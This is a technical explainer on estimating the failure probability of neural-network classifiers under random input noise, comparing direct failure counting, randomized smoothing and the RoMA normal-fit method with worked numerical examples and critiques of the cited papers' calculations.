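# Estimating neural-network robustness by random sampling when confidence scores are not normally distributed

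## What is estimated, and why counting failures is not always enough

A neural network is robust if small changes to its input leave its answer the same. Sensor noise, a scratched lens or faulty transmission can slightly alter an image before it reaches the network. An engineer putting an image classifier into a vehicle or aircraft needs to know how often such changes will lead to a wrong answer. The engineer can alter a test image at random many times, run the network on each altered copy and estimate the probability of a wrong answer from the results. When wrong answers are too rare to count, some methods fit a normal distribution (a bell curve) to the network's confidence scores and calculate the probability from that. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how well the distribution fits, and confidence scores are often not normally distributed.

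### From logits to confidence scores

A classifier takes an input, such as an image stored as a list of pixel values, and picks one label from a fixed list. It first computes a logit for each label, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns these logits into confidence scores. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results, so every score lies between 0 and 1 and the scores add up to 1. The classifier picks the label with the highest score.

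Suppose a network has three labels, cat, dog and truck, and computes logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 for an image. Raising e to each logit gives about 7.4, 2.7 and 1.1, which add up to 11.2. Dividing each by this sum gives confidence scores of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, so the answer is "cat". The calculation does not ensure that answers with a score of 0.66 are right 66% of the time, even though the score looks like a probability.

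### What counts as a failure

A perturbation is a random change to the input, no larger than a radius ε. This limit usually applies to each pixel separately, so if pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.04, no pixel may change by more than 0.04. Robustness depends on the distribution of the changes as well as their size. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an image classifier by adding noise of radius 0.10 to photographs it had classified correctly without noise. The classifier kept the right label 62% of the time under uniform noise, in which every value within the radius is equally likely, and 44% of the time under Gaussian noise.

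A changed label is not always dangerous. In *RoMA*, the best-known method for estimating robustness from a normal fit, Levy and Katz (2021) point out that a safety-critical system should warn its operator when the winning label scores only 20%, but a wrong label that scores 80% would trigger no warning. They therefore set a failure threshold, δ, and disregard wrong labels that score below it. The relevant quantity is the runner-up score, which is the highest score of any label other than the one the original image received. The label with this score ranks second on the original image but may rank first on a perturbed copy, as it does in the two copies below.

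| Image | Logits (cat, dog, truck) | Confidence scores | Answer | Runner-up score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 | 0.66, 0.24, 0.10 | cat | 0.24 |
| Copy A | 1.5, 1.7, 0.1 | 0.41, 0.49, 0.10 | dog | 0.49 |
| Copy B | 1.2, 2.2, 0.1 | 0.25, 0.67, 0.08 | dog | 0.67 |

With δ = 0.6, copy B is a failure and copy A is not, although the answer has changed in both. The failure probability p is the probability that a random perturbation of the original image pushes the runner-up score above δ:

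p = P(runner-up score of x > δ), for x drawn at random within radius ε of the original input.

The robustness score is 1 − p. Both p and the score apply to a single input and depend on the radius, the threshold and the noise distribution.

The threshold δ has to be at least 0.5 to ensure that only wrong answers count as failures. Scores add up to 1, so a label with a score above 0.5 must be the network's answer. At δ = 0.4, a copy with scores of 0.50 for cat and 0.45 for dog would count as a failure even though the network still answers "cat".

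Other work defines failure differently, so the resulting numbers are not interchangeable. *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) drops the threshold and counts every change of label. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) also counts every change of label, but uses logits. It subtracts the original label's logit from the highest other logit and counts a result of zero or more as a failure. Copy A fails by that rule because 1.7 − 1.5 = 0.2.

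All these definitions compare the network's new answer with its original one, which may have been wrong. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) observe in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* that a network can satisfy such a measure by always making the same incorrect prediction. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring robustness only on inputs that the network originally classifies correctly.

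### Does a failure exist, or how likely is it?

Much of the research on robustness concerns the worst case, which is whether any perturbation within the radius changes the label. Attack algorithms search for such a perturbation, while formal verification tools try to prove that none exists, which can take exponentially longer as the network grows. Webb and colleagues object that a yes-or-no answer is uninformative for most real networks, because one counterexample is enough to fail a network but does not show whether failing inputs fill half of the region around the image or a trillionth of it.

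The two measures can give nearly opposite results for the same network. Zhang and colleagues tested a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, trained in the ordinary way on the CIFAR-10 collection of small photographs. It classified 94.85% of the test images correctly, but 0.0% under their strongest attack. Under uniform random noise of radius 0.03, the images it had classified correctly kept their label 97.64% of the time on average. Almost every image had perturbations nearby that would make the network fail, but random noise seldom hit them. The average also hides differences between images, since about 90% of them had a failure probability of 1% or less.

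The appropriate measure depends on where the perturbations come from. Wang and colleagues give the example of a network that diagnoses disease from scans made on imperfect equipment. It might withstand every perturbation on 80% of scans and still misdiagnose many of the other patients because of ordinary noise. They would prefer a network that withstands 95% of random perturbations overall, even if an attacker could defeat it on more of the scans. The preference reverses when there is a real attacker, because someone who searches for a failing input will find it however rare it is. Levy and Katz therefore restrict their method to natural disturbances, since a robustness score from random sampling is not evidence of security.

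### Counting failures directly

The simplest estimate of p needs no assumption about the scores. Draw n independent perturbed copies, count the failures and divide by n. Each copy is a trial that fails with probability p, so its outcome (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise) has variance p(1 − p). The average of n such trials has variance p(1 − p)/n, and its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is the square root of that:

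standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

If p is 4% and n is 1,000, the standard error is 0.6 percentage points. The estimate will then be within about 1.2 points of the true value 95% of the time, which is accurate enough for many purposes.

Counting failures takes many samples when the failure probability p is small. The standard error divided by p is roughly 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures in n samples. Getting the standard error down to about 10% of p therefore takes about 100 failures. That requires about 10,000 samples when p is 1 in 100, 1 million when p is 1 in 10,000, and 100 billion when p is 1 in a billion.

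Often the sample contains no failures, and the usual error formula then doesn't work. When the failure probability p is small, *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives a confidence interval whose half-width is a multiple of √(p̂/n), where p̂ is the observed failure rate and n is the number of samples. At p̂ = 0 the interval shrinks to the single point zero, although a sample without failures doesn't prove that p is zero.

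A better calculation starts from the chance of a clean run. If the failure probability is p, all n copies pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the largest failure probability that a clean run cannot exclude at 95% confidence:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 in the bound 3/n is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded from 2.996. After 1,000 copies without a failure, the bound is 0.3%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" for samples larger than 30 to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death. For ten trials without a failure, the rule gives 30%, but the exact bound is 26%. The bound is easy to mistake for an estimate. A network with a true failure probability of 0.2% would still produce no failures in 1,000 samples about one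 time in seven.

The formula can also be solved for the number of failure-free samples needed to meet a target. For a failure probability below one in a thousand at 95% confidence, *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives about 2,995. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,700. At 99% confidence, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100. For a target of one in a billion, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) gives three billion failure-free runs at 95% confidence, and the same calculation at 99% gives 4.6 billion.

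Levy and Katz call direct counting infeasible for this reason. In one of their experiments, they processed 10,000 images with 1,000 perturbed copies each in 37 minutes. At that pace, 4.6 billion copies of a single image would take about 12 days, which is slow but feasible, and the same test on all 10,000 images would take more than 300 years. But the average failure probabilities they report range from 0.6% for trucks to 2.9% for cats, and a few thousand samples per image are enough to count failures at those rates. Counting becomes impractical when the target probability is very small or there are very many inputs.

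### Where one in a billion comes from

Targets this small come mainly from aviation. Under the US aviation regulator's guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable", meaning an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour. The number dates from British regulators' work on Concorde in the 1960s. They estimated about one severe accident per million flight hours and attributed roughly 10% of these accidents to the aircraft's systems, or 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. They later divided this equally among an assumed hundred catastrophic failure conditions, giving 10⁻⁹ each. The FAA adds that meeting the number is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur.

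A failure rate per hour and a failure probability per perturbation are different quantities. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) adopts 10⁻⁹ per operational hour as the highest acceptable failure rate for a car's camera-based emergency braking system. (The paper uses δ both for this limit and for the score threshold in RoMA.) It then compares the limit with a failure probability estimated from perturbed images. The paper's formula weights each kind of disturbance by how often it occurs, but gives constant sensor noise a weight of 1, so it doesn't account for the number of images per hour.

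That number can greatly change the result. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour. If each image failed independently with probability 10⁻⁹, the system would misclassify an image about once in 9,300 hours, a rate some 100,000 times higher than the aviation figure. Real conversions are harder because successive images resemble each other, a scratch on the lens affects all of them, and one wrong label among thirty may have no effect on the brakes. Setting an hourly target for a classifier therefore requires a model of these effects as well as a failure probability.

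### Reading a probability off a normal curve

Some methods, such as multilevel splitting, which Webb and colleagues use, and importance sampling, need fewer samples because they steer them toward failures. A normal fit instead uses the scores themselves. Direct counting records only whether a copy's runner-up score exceeded δ, but the score also shows how far the copy was from failing, and one can try to extend the distribution of a thousand scores beyond the highest of them.

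The normal distribution is the usual choice of shape. Its curve is symmetric and falls away quickly on both sides, and two numbers determine it completely: the mean μ, which fixes the centre, and the standard deviation σ, which fixes the width. About 68% of values lie within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two. The distance from the mean to the failure threshold, in standard deviations, is the z-score:

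z = (δ − μ)/σ.

If the runner-up scores are normally distributed, the z-score alone determines the failure probability, which is the area under the curve beyond z. The table compares this area with the number of clean samples that direct counting would need to support the same probability at 95% confidence.

| z-score | Area beyond it | Clean samples needed by counting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 130 |
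| 3 | 0.13% | 2,200 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 95,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 10 million |
| 6 | 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

Suppose that 1,000 perturbed copies of an image have runner-up scores with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.06, and that the failure threshold is 0.60. The z-score is (0.60 − 0.30)/0.06 = 5, so the fitted normal curve gives a failure probability of about one in 3.5 million. If the scores are normal, the highest of the thousand will typically be near 0.49, so the sample will almost certainly contain no failures. Counting failures in the same sample could then support only the claim that the failure probability is below 0.3%. The fitted estimate is about 10,000 times smaller and needs no more samples, but the entire difference depends on the assumption that the scores follow a normal curve between 0.49 and 0.60, where there are no data to check it.

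## Finding where a method relies on the normal distribution

The estimate of one failure in 3.5 million depends on the runner-up scores following a normal distribution. Many other methods for estimating robustness also have a normal distribution in their formulas, but don't assume that these scores follow one. Someone judging an estimate therefore has to find out which quantity the method treats as normal.

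| Quantity treated as normal | What this allows | When it is safe | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added to the input | Calculating how the noisy copies move when the input changes | Whenever the tester generates the noise | Add noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to every pixel |
| Confidence scores of one input's perturbed copies | Estimating failures too rare to appear in the sample | Only if the scores follow the curve beyond the failure threshold | Scores with mean 0.30 and standard deviation 0.06 exceed 0.60 once in 3.5 million copies |
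| Error of a sample average | Putting a margin of error on a counted failure rate | When the sample contains plenty of failures and plenty of passes | 40 failures in 1,000 copies give 4%, plus or minus 1.2 points |
| Robustness scores of different inputs | Estimating how many inputs miss a required score | Only if the scores form a bell curve, which is unlikely when most are near 100% | With mean 98% and standard deviation 1%, about one image in 740 scores below 95% |

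The standard deviation in the formula usually shows which case applies. If the tester chose it, it is the standard deviation of the noise. If it has the form √(p(1 − p)/n), it describes the error of an average and shrinks as the sample grows. If it is calculated from the scores of one input's perturbed copies, it approaches a fixed value as the tester draws more copies, and a method that turns it into a failure probability needs those scores to be normally distributed. If it is calculated from the robustness scores of many inputs, it suggests that the method makes an assumption about those inputs.

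The only assumption at issue in a normal fit is that confidence scores are normally distributed. Levy and Katz attribute this assumption to two earlier papers, one of which introduced the standard form of randomized smoothing. That technique uses a normal distribution for the noise it adds to inputs, not for the confidence scores.

### Normal noise and randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into a new one whose answers provably withstand small changes to the input, including changes chosen by an attacker. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), the new classifier returns the label that the original classifier gives most often when normally distributed noise is added to the input. The noise is independent for each pixel and has standard deviation σ, which the tester chooses. Unlike the perturbations limited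 by ε, the noise has no maximum size.

Their procedure for certifying one image has four steps:

1. Run the original classifier on 100 noisy copies and note the most common label, say "cat".
2. Run it on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the "cat" answers.
3. Calculate from the count a lower bound p_A on the true probability of "cat", at 99.9% confidence.
4. If p_A is above one half, issue a certificate with radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Otherwise issue none.

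Φ(z) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of the z-score z, and Φ⁻¹ converts an area back into a z-score. The certificate guarantees that the smoothed classifier outputs "cat" for every image less than R away from the original, where distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

The lower bound in step 3 is a Clopper–Pearson bound, which is valid at any sample size and uses no normal approximation. It comes directly from the binomial distribution, which gives the exact probability of each possible count in n independent trials. If k of the n copies are classified as "cat", the bound is the value of p at which k or more "cat" answers would have a probability of 0.1%. When all n copies are classified as "cat", pⁿ = 0.001, so the bound is 0.001^(1/n). The upper bound for a sample without failures came from the same calculation at 95% confidence.

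Suppose σ is 0.5 and the network labels 99,000 of the 100,000 copies "cat". The Clopper–Pearson bound is then about 0.989, the corresponding z-score is 2.29, and the radius is about 1.1. For scale, Cohen and colleagues note that a change of size 1.0 could alter one pixel by its full range of 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

The normal function enters the radius because of the noise. Changing the image by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. The tester knows only that the original classifier answers "cat" on at least a share p_A of the old cloud, so the proof looks for the classifier that would lose the most "cat" answers in the move. That classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the direction of the move, at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from the original image. After the move, its share of "cat" answers is

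Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ),

which stays above one half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). In the example, a change of size 0.5 lowers the share to Φ(2.29 − 1), or about 90%, in the worst case.

The proof requires normally distributed noise, and the tester meets this requirement by drawing the noise from a normal distribution. The procedure uses only the original classifier's labels, so the classifier's confidence scores can have any distribution. Cohen and colleagues stress that their theorem "assumes nothing about f", where f is the original classifier.

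Normal noise doesn't produce normal scores either, except in the special case of a linear classifier with two labels, which Cohen and colleagues work out. Such a classifier multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight, adds up the results and picks a label by the sign of the total, so normal noise on the pixels gives a normally distributed total. A neural network is not linear, so this argument doesn't extend to its logits, let alone its confidence scores.

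The guarantee covers every change within the radius, but it applies to the smoothed classifier, which has to run the original one many times for each answer. It doesn't give the probability that the original classifier fails on a single perturbed image, which is what a normal fit estimates.

### Normal error in a sample average

By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent samples is approximately normally distributed even if the samples themselves are not, provided they have finite variance. Each copy adds either 0 or 1 to the count of failures, yet the average of a thousand such values can be close to normal. This justifies the margin of 1.2 percentage points around a failure rate of 4%.

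The central limit theorem does not imply that single scores are normally distributed. Suppose that 90% of an image's perturbed copies have a runner-up score of 0.1 and the other 10% have a score of 0.7. The mean is 0.16 and the standard deviation is 0.18. In samples of 1,000 copies, the average score will be approximately normal around 0.16, with a standard error of about 0.006. The single scores still take only two values, whatever the sample size. A normal curve fitted to them puts 0.7% of copies above a failure threshold of 0.6, but the true share is 10%.

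Work on making smoothing cheaper shows a sound use of the theorem. Certifying one photograph from ImageNet, a large image collection, took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, calculated how much of the radius a tester loses by using fewer copies. The Clopper–Pearson bound has no simple formula in general, so they replaced it with a normal approximation:

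lower bound ≈ p̂ − z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n),

where p̂ is the share of copies with the winning label and z is 3.09 for 99.9% confidence. They derived from this that a finite sample reduces the average radius by a fraction of about 1.64z/√n, if the winning label has a probability of at least 0.8 on every image.

The formula predicts that reducing the number of copies from 10,000 to 100 will shrink the radius by 48%. In measurements on CIFAR-10, the average radius fell by 45% to 49%, depending on the noise level. Using 1,000 copies instead of 10,000 reduced it by only 13% to 19%. The normal approximation was accurate enough for choosing a sample size, and it assumed nothing about the confidence scores.

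The normal approximation is less suitable for computing the certificate when nearly all the copies agree. Seferis and colleagues assume at least 30 samples and a probability that is not close to 0 or 1. If all 100 copies of an image keep their label, p̂ is 1 and the estimated standard error is zero, so the approximate lower bound is also 1 and the radius is infinite. For the same result, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound is 0.933, which gives a radius of 1.5σ.

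The usual error formula for direct counting also wrongly gives an error of zero when a sample contains no failures. This can still happen with more than 30 copies, because the accuracy of the normal approximation depends on the expected number of failures as well as the number of copies. If the true failure probability is 1%, a sample of 100 copies will contain no failures 37% of the time.

### Normal robustness scores across inputs

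A tester may use robustness scores from several hundred images to estimate how robust the system will be on the images it processes in use. If the tested images are a random sample of those images, the central limit theorem implies that the error in the average score is approximately normal. The theorem doesn't justify using a normal distribution to estimate the share of images that score below some minimum, because that share depends on how the individual scores are distributed.

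In work on smoothing, Seferis and colleagues estimated the probability of the correct label under noise for many images, using 100,000 noisy copies of each. In every combination of model and dataset they tried, most of the probabilities lay in a narrow interval just below 1, and the distribution did not resemble a normal curve or any other familiar family. A normal curve fitted to such data can imply probabilities above 1 for some images and give the wrong number of images with low probabilities.

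The choice of distribution matters most for measures that describe the weakest inputs. *Robustness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (Kielhöfer, 2024) models robustness as a probability distribution and uses its 0.05 quantile, the value below which 5% of the distribution lies. With few inputs, such a quantile depends heavily on the family of distributions chosen. The choice also needs care in gRoMA, which extends RoMA by combining scores across a whole category of inputs.

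### Which methods assume normal confidence scores

According to Levy and Katz, the leading earlier methods use random sampling and assume that the confidence scores of perturbed images are normally distributed. They cite Cohen and colleagues and a 2021 conference paper by Huang and colleagues, *Statistical Certification of Acceptable Robustness for Neural Networks*. They argue that this assumption often fails.

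Cohen and colleagues sample at random, but they use a normal distribution only for the noise. It is therefore wrong to attribute to them the assumption that scores are normally distributed, and the objection that scores are often not normal does not apply to randomized smoothing.

The abstract of the paper by Huang and colleagues doesn't support the attribution either. It describes statistical certificates of robustness against random noise and names Hoeffding's inequality as their basis. This inequality limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true mean. For n independent values between 0 and 1, the probability that the average falls short of the mean by t or more is at most

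e^(−2nt²).

Hoeffding's inequality allows values to have any distribution within a fixed range, so a certificate based only on it needs neither normal scores nor the central limit theorem. After 1,000 copies without a failure, it limits the failure probability to 3.9% at 95% confidence, whereas the exact binomial bound is 0.3%. Hoeffding's bound is looser because it uses only the range of the values and ignores the fact that each copy either passes or fails.

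*PRoA* (2022) tests whether a network withstands a random perturbation with probability at least 1 − τ, where τ is the tolerated failure probability. It treats the distribution of the results as unknown and uses an adaptive version of Hoeffding's inequality, which remains valid when the tester decides during sampling whether to continue. The ordinary version requires a sample size fixed in advance, because checking the results repeatedly and stopping when they look favourable gives the tester more chances to be misled.

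In 2025, Levy and colleagues repeated the claim about earlier work and added a second confusion. They wrote that tests have revealed limits to "the validity of Central Limit Theorem assumptions", and cited the original RoMA paper. In that paper, Levy and Katz found that the runner-up scores of most images failed a test of normality. This is evidence against fitting a normal curve to single scores, but not against the theorem, which holds for almost any distribution of single scores.

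Among these methods, only RoMA and its adaptation to language models need normally distributed scores. RoMA tests the scores for normality, transforms them if they fail, and gives no estimate if the transformed scores fail too. Levy and Katz are therefore right that it doesn't take normality for granted, but every estimate it gives comes from a normal curve fitted to the original or transformed scores. Fitting the curve to logits instead avoids the limits of 0 and 1, but the shape of the tail still needs justification.

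## How to estimate a failure probability from a normal fit

RoMA needs one input, a radius ε, a failure threshold δ, a noise distribution and a number of copies n. It returns either a robustness score for that input or a failure notice. The algorithm that Levy and Katz give comes down to six steps:

1. Draw n perturbed copies of the input.
2. Run the network on each copy and record the runner-up score.
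3. Apply the Anderson–Darling test to the n scores. If the p-value exceeds 0.15, accept the scores as normal and go to step 5.
4. Otherwise apply a Box–Cox transformation to the scores and test again. If the transformed scores fail too, return "Fail" and stop.
5. Calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the accepted scores.
6. Calculate z = (δ − μ)/σ, transforming δ first if step 4 transformed the scores. Return Φ(z), the area to the left of z, as the robustness score.

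The failure probability is 1 − Φ(z).

### Drawing copies and recording scores

For images, Levy and Katz draw perturbations uniformly within the radius. They use 1,000 copies per image in their experiments and 10,000 in their two worked examples.

For text, Levy and colleagues replace words at random positions in a sentence. They measure similarity between words using word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words with related meanings have similar lists. Each replacement must have a similarity above 1 − ε to the original word, with ε set to 0.35. They generate up to 1,000 versions of each sentence this way, and the remaining steps are the same as for images.

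Step 2 is easy to get wrong. Levy and colleagues describe the runner-up score as the second-highest score, which is correct only when the network keeps its original answer. In the earlier example, the answer for Copy B changed from cat to dog, so its runner-up score is 0.67 but its second-highest score is 0.25. A second-highest score cannot exceed 0.5, so a program that recorded it would find no failures at a threshold of 0.6, even if the network failed often.

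### The Anderson–Darling test

The test compares the sample with the normal curve that has the same mean and standard deviation. Sort the scores from lowest to highest as y₁ to yₙ, and let F(y) be the share of the fitted curve that lies below y. The statistic is

A² = −n − (1/n) Σ (2i − 1)[ln F(yᵢ) + ln(1 − F(yₙ₊₁₋ᵢ))],

where the sum runs over i from 1 to n. If the curve fits well, the values of F spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about a tenth of the scores below the point where F is 0.1, and so on. The more uneven they are, the larger A² becomes.

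The same statistic can be written as a sum of squared gaps, each divided by F(1 − F). The gap at each point along the curve is the difference between the share of the sample below that point and the share of the curve below it, F. Stephens (1979) explains in *The Anderson-Darling Statistic* that the division compensates for gaps necessarily shrinking in the tails, since both shares approach 0 at one end and 1 at the other. A gap where F is 1% counts about 25 times as much as an equal gap in the middle.

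Stephens applies the test to the weights of eleven men, ten of them between 148 and 195 pounds and one of 236. The mean is 172 and the standard deviation is 24.95. The lightest man is 0.96 standard deviations below the mean, so his F is 0.168, about twice the expected value for the lowest of eleven draws from a normal distribution, because the heaviest man's weight has widened the fitted curve. A² is 0.947, or 1.029 after a correction for the small sample, and normal data would produce a value that high only about 1% of the time. With 1,000 scores, the correction is less than 0.1%.

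That 1% is the p-value, the probability that a sample from a true normal distribution would fit at least as badly. A low p-value or a high A² is evidence against normality. Levy and Katz write that they accept a distribution if the test returns a "score value" greater than 0.15. This rule makes sense only if the score is the p-value, because accepting high values of A² would select the worst fits.

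At the usual 5% level, the Anderson-Darling test rejects normality when its statistic, A², exceeds 0.752. *Anderson-Darling Test*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, reports A² for four sets of 1,000 random numbers. It was 0.26 for numbers from a normal distribution and 5.8 for the double exponential, which is symmetric but has heavier tails. It was 83 for the strongly skewed lognormal and 289 for the Cauchy, whose tails are heavier still.

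A cut-off of 0.15 is stricter. It corresponds to an A² of about 0.56 and rejects 15% of samples that really are normal. It is also the highest significance level that SciPy, a Python library, tabulates for the normal distribution. Before version 1.17, SciPy's function returned A² and a list of critical values but no p-value, so users had to apply the rule by comparing A² with the critical value for 15%.

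The correct critical value for A² is the one for a curve fitted to the sample. Stephens points out that fitting the mean and standard deviation brings the curve closer to the data, which makes A² smaller. At the 5% level, the critical value is 0.752 for a fitted curve, compared with 2.49 when the mean and standard deviation are known in advance. A tester who used 2.49 for a fitted curve would accept many samples that the test should reject.

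### The Box–Cox transformation

When the scores fail the test, RoMA replaces each score x with

(x^λ − 1)/λ if λ is not 0, and ln x if λ is 0.

A λ of 1 subtracts 1 from every score and does not change the shape of the distribution. A λ of 0.5 acts like a square root. Values below 1 compress the upper part of the scale relative to the lower part, which shortens a long upper tail, and values above 1 do the opposite. With λ = 0.534, the distance between scores of 0.2 and 0.3 grows to 0.19, while the distance between 0.5 and 0.6 grows to only 0.13.

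Levy and Katz let SciPy choose λ by maximum likelihood. For each candidate λ, the program transforms the scores, fits a normal curve and calculates how probable the observed scores would be under it, then keeps the λ with the highest likelihood. In an example from NIST, the best value is 0.28. Scores near the middle of the distribution largely determine λ because there are more of them, but the failure probability depends on the tail.

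The transformation works only on positive numbers. Softmax scores are always above zero in theory, but a computer can round a very small one to exactly zero, and SciPy then can't estimate λ.

A tester who transforms the scores must also transform the threshold δ, using the same λ. Box–Cox preserves order, so a score exceeds δ exactly when the transformed score exceeds the transformed δ. When transforming δ in SciPy, the tester has to supply the λ found for the scores. If the scores passed the first test, they were not transformed, so δ must stay as it is.

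The printed algorithm is misleading because its z-score line always transforms δ. This appears to be an error, since Levy and Katz leave δ unchanged in their first worked example, where the scores needed no transformation. Either mistake with δ drastically changes the estimate. Forgetting to transform it in their second example would give a z-score of 15 and a failure probability of about 10⁻⁵¹. Transforming it in the first example, even with λ = 1, would give a z-score of −15 and a failure probability of practically 1.

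### First example: scores that pass

In the first example, the runner-up scores of 10,000 perturbed copies of a test image had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059, and they passed the test. With δ = 0.6,

z = (0.6 − 0.499)/0.059 = 1.71,

which gives a robustness score of 95.7% and a failure probability of 4.3%. Levy and Katz print a z-score of 1.741 and a robustness score of 95.91%. Rounding in the printed mean and standard deviation could raise z to 1.735 at most, so it doesn't quite explain the difference, but a quarter of a percentage point hardly matters here.

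The normal fit wasn't needed for this image. At a failure probability of 4.3%, about 430 of the 10,000 copies would have failed, and counting them would have given an estimate with a standard error of 0.20 percentage points. If the scores are exactly normal, the fit lowers the standard error to 0.14 points, about the same reduction as doubling the number of copies.

The example also shows how much the score depends on δ. A mean of 0.499 implies that about 49% of the copies have a runner-up score above 0.5, and the network has changed its answer on all of those. The robustness score is still above 95% because most of the wrong answers have confidence scores below 0.6.

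### Second example: scores that need transforming

The scores in the second example failed the first test. SciPy chose λ = 0.534, and the transformed scores passed, with a mean of −0.79 and a standard deviation of 0.092. The transformed threshold is

(0.6^0.534 − 1)/0.534 = −0.447,

so z = (−0.447 + 0.79)/0.092 = 3.73. The failure probability is about 1 in 10,000. Levy and Katz report a z-score of 3.71, which agrees apart from rounding, and a robustness score of 99.98%. A z-score of 3.71 corresponds to 99.99%, so their printed score implies about twice the failure probability that their z-score does.

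The printed figures are also enough to calculate the estimate without the transformation. If the transformed scores are exactly normal, the original scores have a mean of 0.361 and a standard deviation of 0.057. The threshold is 4.19 standard deviations above this mean, so a normal curve with these values gives a failure probability of about 1 in 73,000. Transforming the scores therefore raised the estimate about sevenfold. Levy and Katz don't make this comparison. The table repeats the calculation for a lower and a higher threshold.

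| Threshold δ | Fit to transformed scores | Fit to original scores | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 91 | 1 in 137 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 73,000 | 7 |
| 0.7 | 1 in 4.7 million | 1 in 730 million | 155 |

The two curves are fitted to the same scores and nearly agree where data are plentiful, but they diverge quickly beyond that. The sample is useful for choosing between them only at the lowest threshold. Of 10,000 copies, the transformed fit predicts that about 110 will score above 0.5, and the other fit predicts about 73. Counting would probably reveal that difference. Above 0.6, the expected numbers are 1 and 0.14, so finding no failures would be unsurprising under either curve.

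The original scores failed the Anderson–Darling test and the transformed scores passed, which favours the transformed fit. But passing doesn't establish that the transformed scores stay normal all the way to the threshold. Another transformation could also pass and give a third estimate.

### How precise the estimate is when the scores are normal

Even with exactly normal scores, μ and σ come from a finite sample and contain random errors. Manufacturers have the same problem when they estimate how many parts will exceed a size limit. Their usual measure for an upper limit is (limit − μ)/(3σ), which is one third of the z-score. NIST's *What is Process Capability?* gives approximate confidence limits for this measure, and multiplying by three turns them into limits for z. For large n, the variance of the estimated z-score is about

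(1 + z²/2)/n.

In the sum 1 + z²/2, the 1 comes from the error in the estimated mean and z²/2 from the error in the estimated standard deviation. If the estimate of σ is 2% too low, z comes out about 2% too high, so this error grows as the threshold gets farther from the mean. At z = 6, the error in the standard deviation accounts for 95% of the variance of the estimated z.

With 1,000 copies and a z-score of 6, the variance is 19/1,000 and the standard error is 0.138, so the 95% range for z is 5.73 to 6.27. The normal tail is so steep there that the failure probability ranges from about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 5 × 10⁻⁹. The table gives the ranges for other z-scores with 1,000 copies.

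| z-score | Estimated failure probability | 95% range | Top of range divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 0.8 to 2.2 × 10⁻³ | 2.6 |
| 4 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.4 to 6.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.8 |
| 5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.9 to 9.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 11 |
| 6 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.2 to 5.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 28 |

The earlier estimate of one failure in 3.5 million, from a z-score of 5, could therefore range from about one in 1.1 million to one in 12 million. Direct counting with 1,000 copies would still be far less precise. More copies narrow the range. With 10,000 copies and a z-score of 6, it runs from 0.6 × 10⁻⁹ to 1.7 × 10⁻⁹.

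RoMA's algorithm returns a single estimate without a range. Someone who has to show that a failure probability is below a limit needs the upper end of the range, which can be above the limit even when the estimate is below it. With 1,000 copies, the fitted estimate has to be as low as about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ before its upper bound, at 95% confidence, falls below 10⁻⁹. Levy and Perl write that RoMA and its extension gRoMA compute an upper bound on a system's true failure rate, but the RoMA algorithm doesn't compute one. In *gRoMA*, Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) add an error term for the average score across many images, but it doesn't include the error in each image's fitted tail.

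When RoMA transforms the scores, it also has to estimate λ, and the formula leaves out the error in that estimate. SciPy can return a confidence interval for λ along with the best value. Repeating the calculation with each end of that interval shows roughly how much the answer depends on λ.

Errors in the shape of the curve can be much larger than any of these. In the second example, with 10,000 copies and a z-score of 3.73, the formula gives a range from 1 in 8,300 to 1 in 13,000. The fit to the original scores gave 1 in 73,000, far outside that range. Drawing more copies would narrow the range around each estimate but would not bring the two estimates closer together.

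### The case for the method

Levy and Katz argue that RoMA suits large networks whose weights and design the tester can't see. The tester only has to run the network and read its confidence scores, but can't use RoMA on a commercial system that returns an answer without scores. Direct counting needs only the labels if every change of label counts as a failure.

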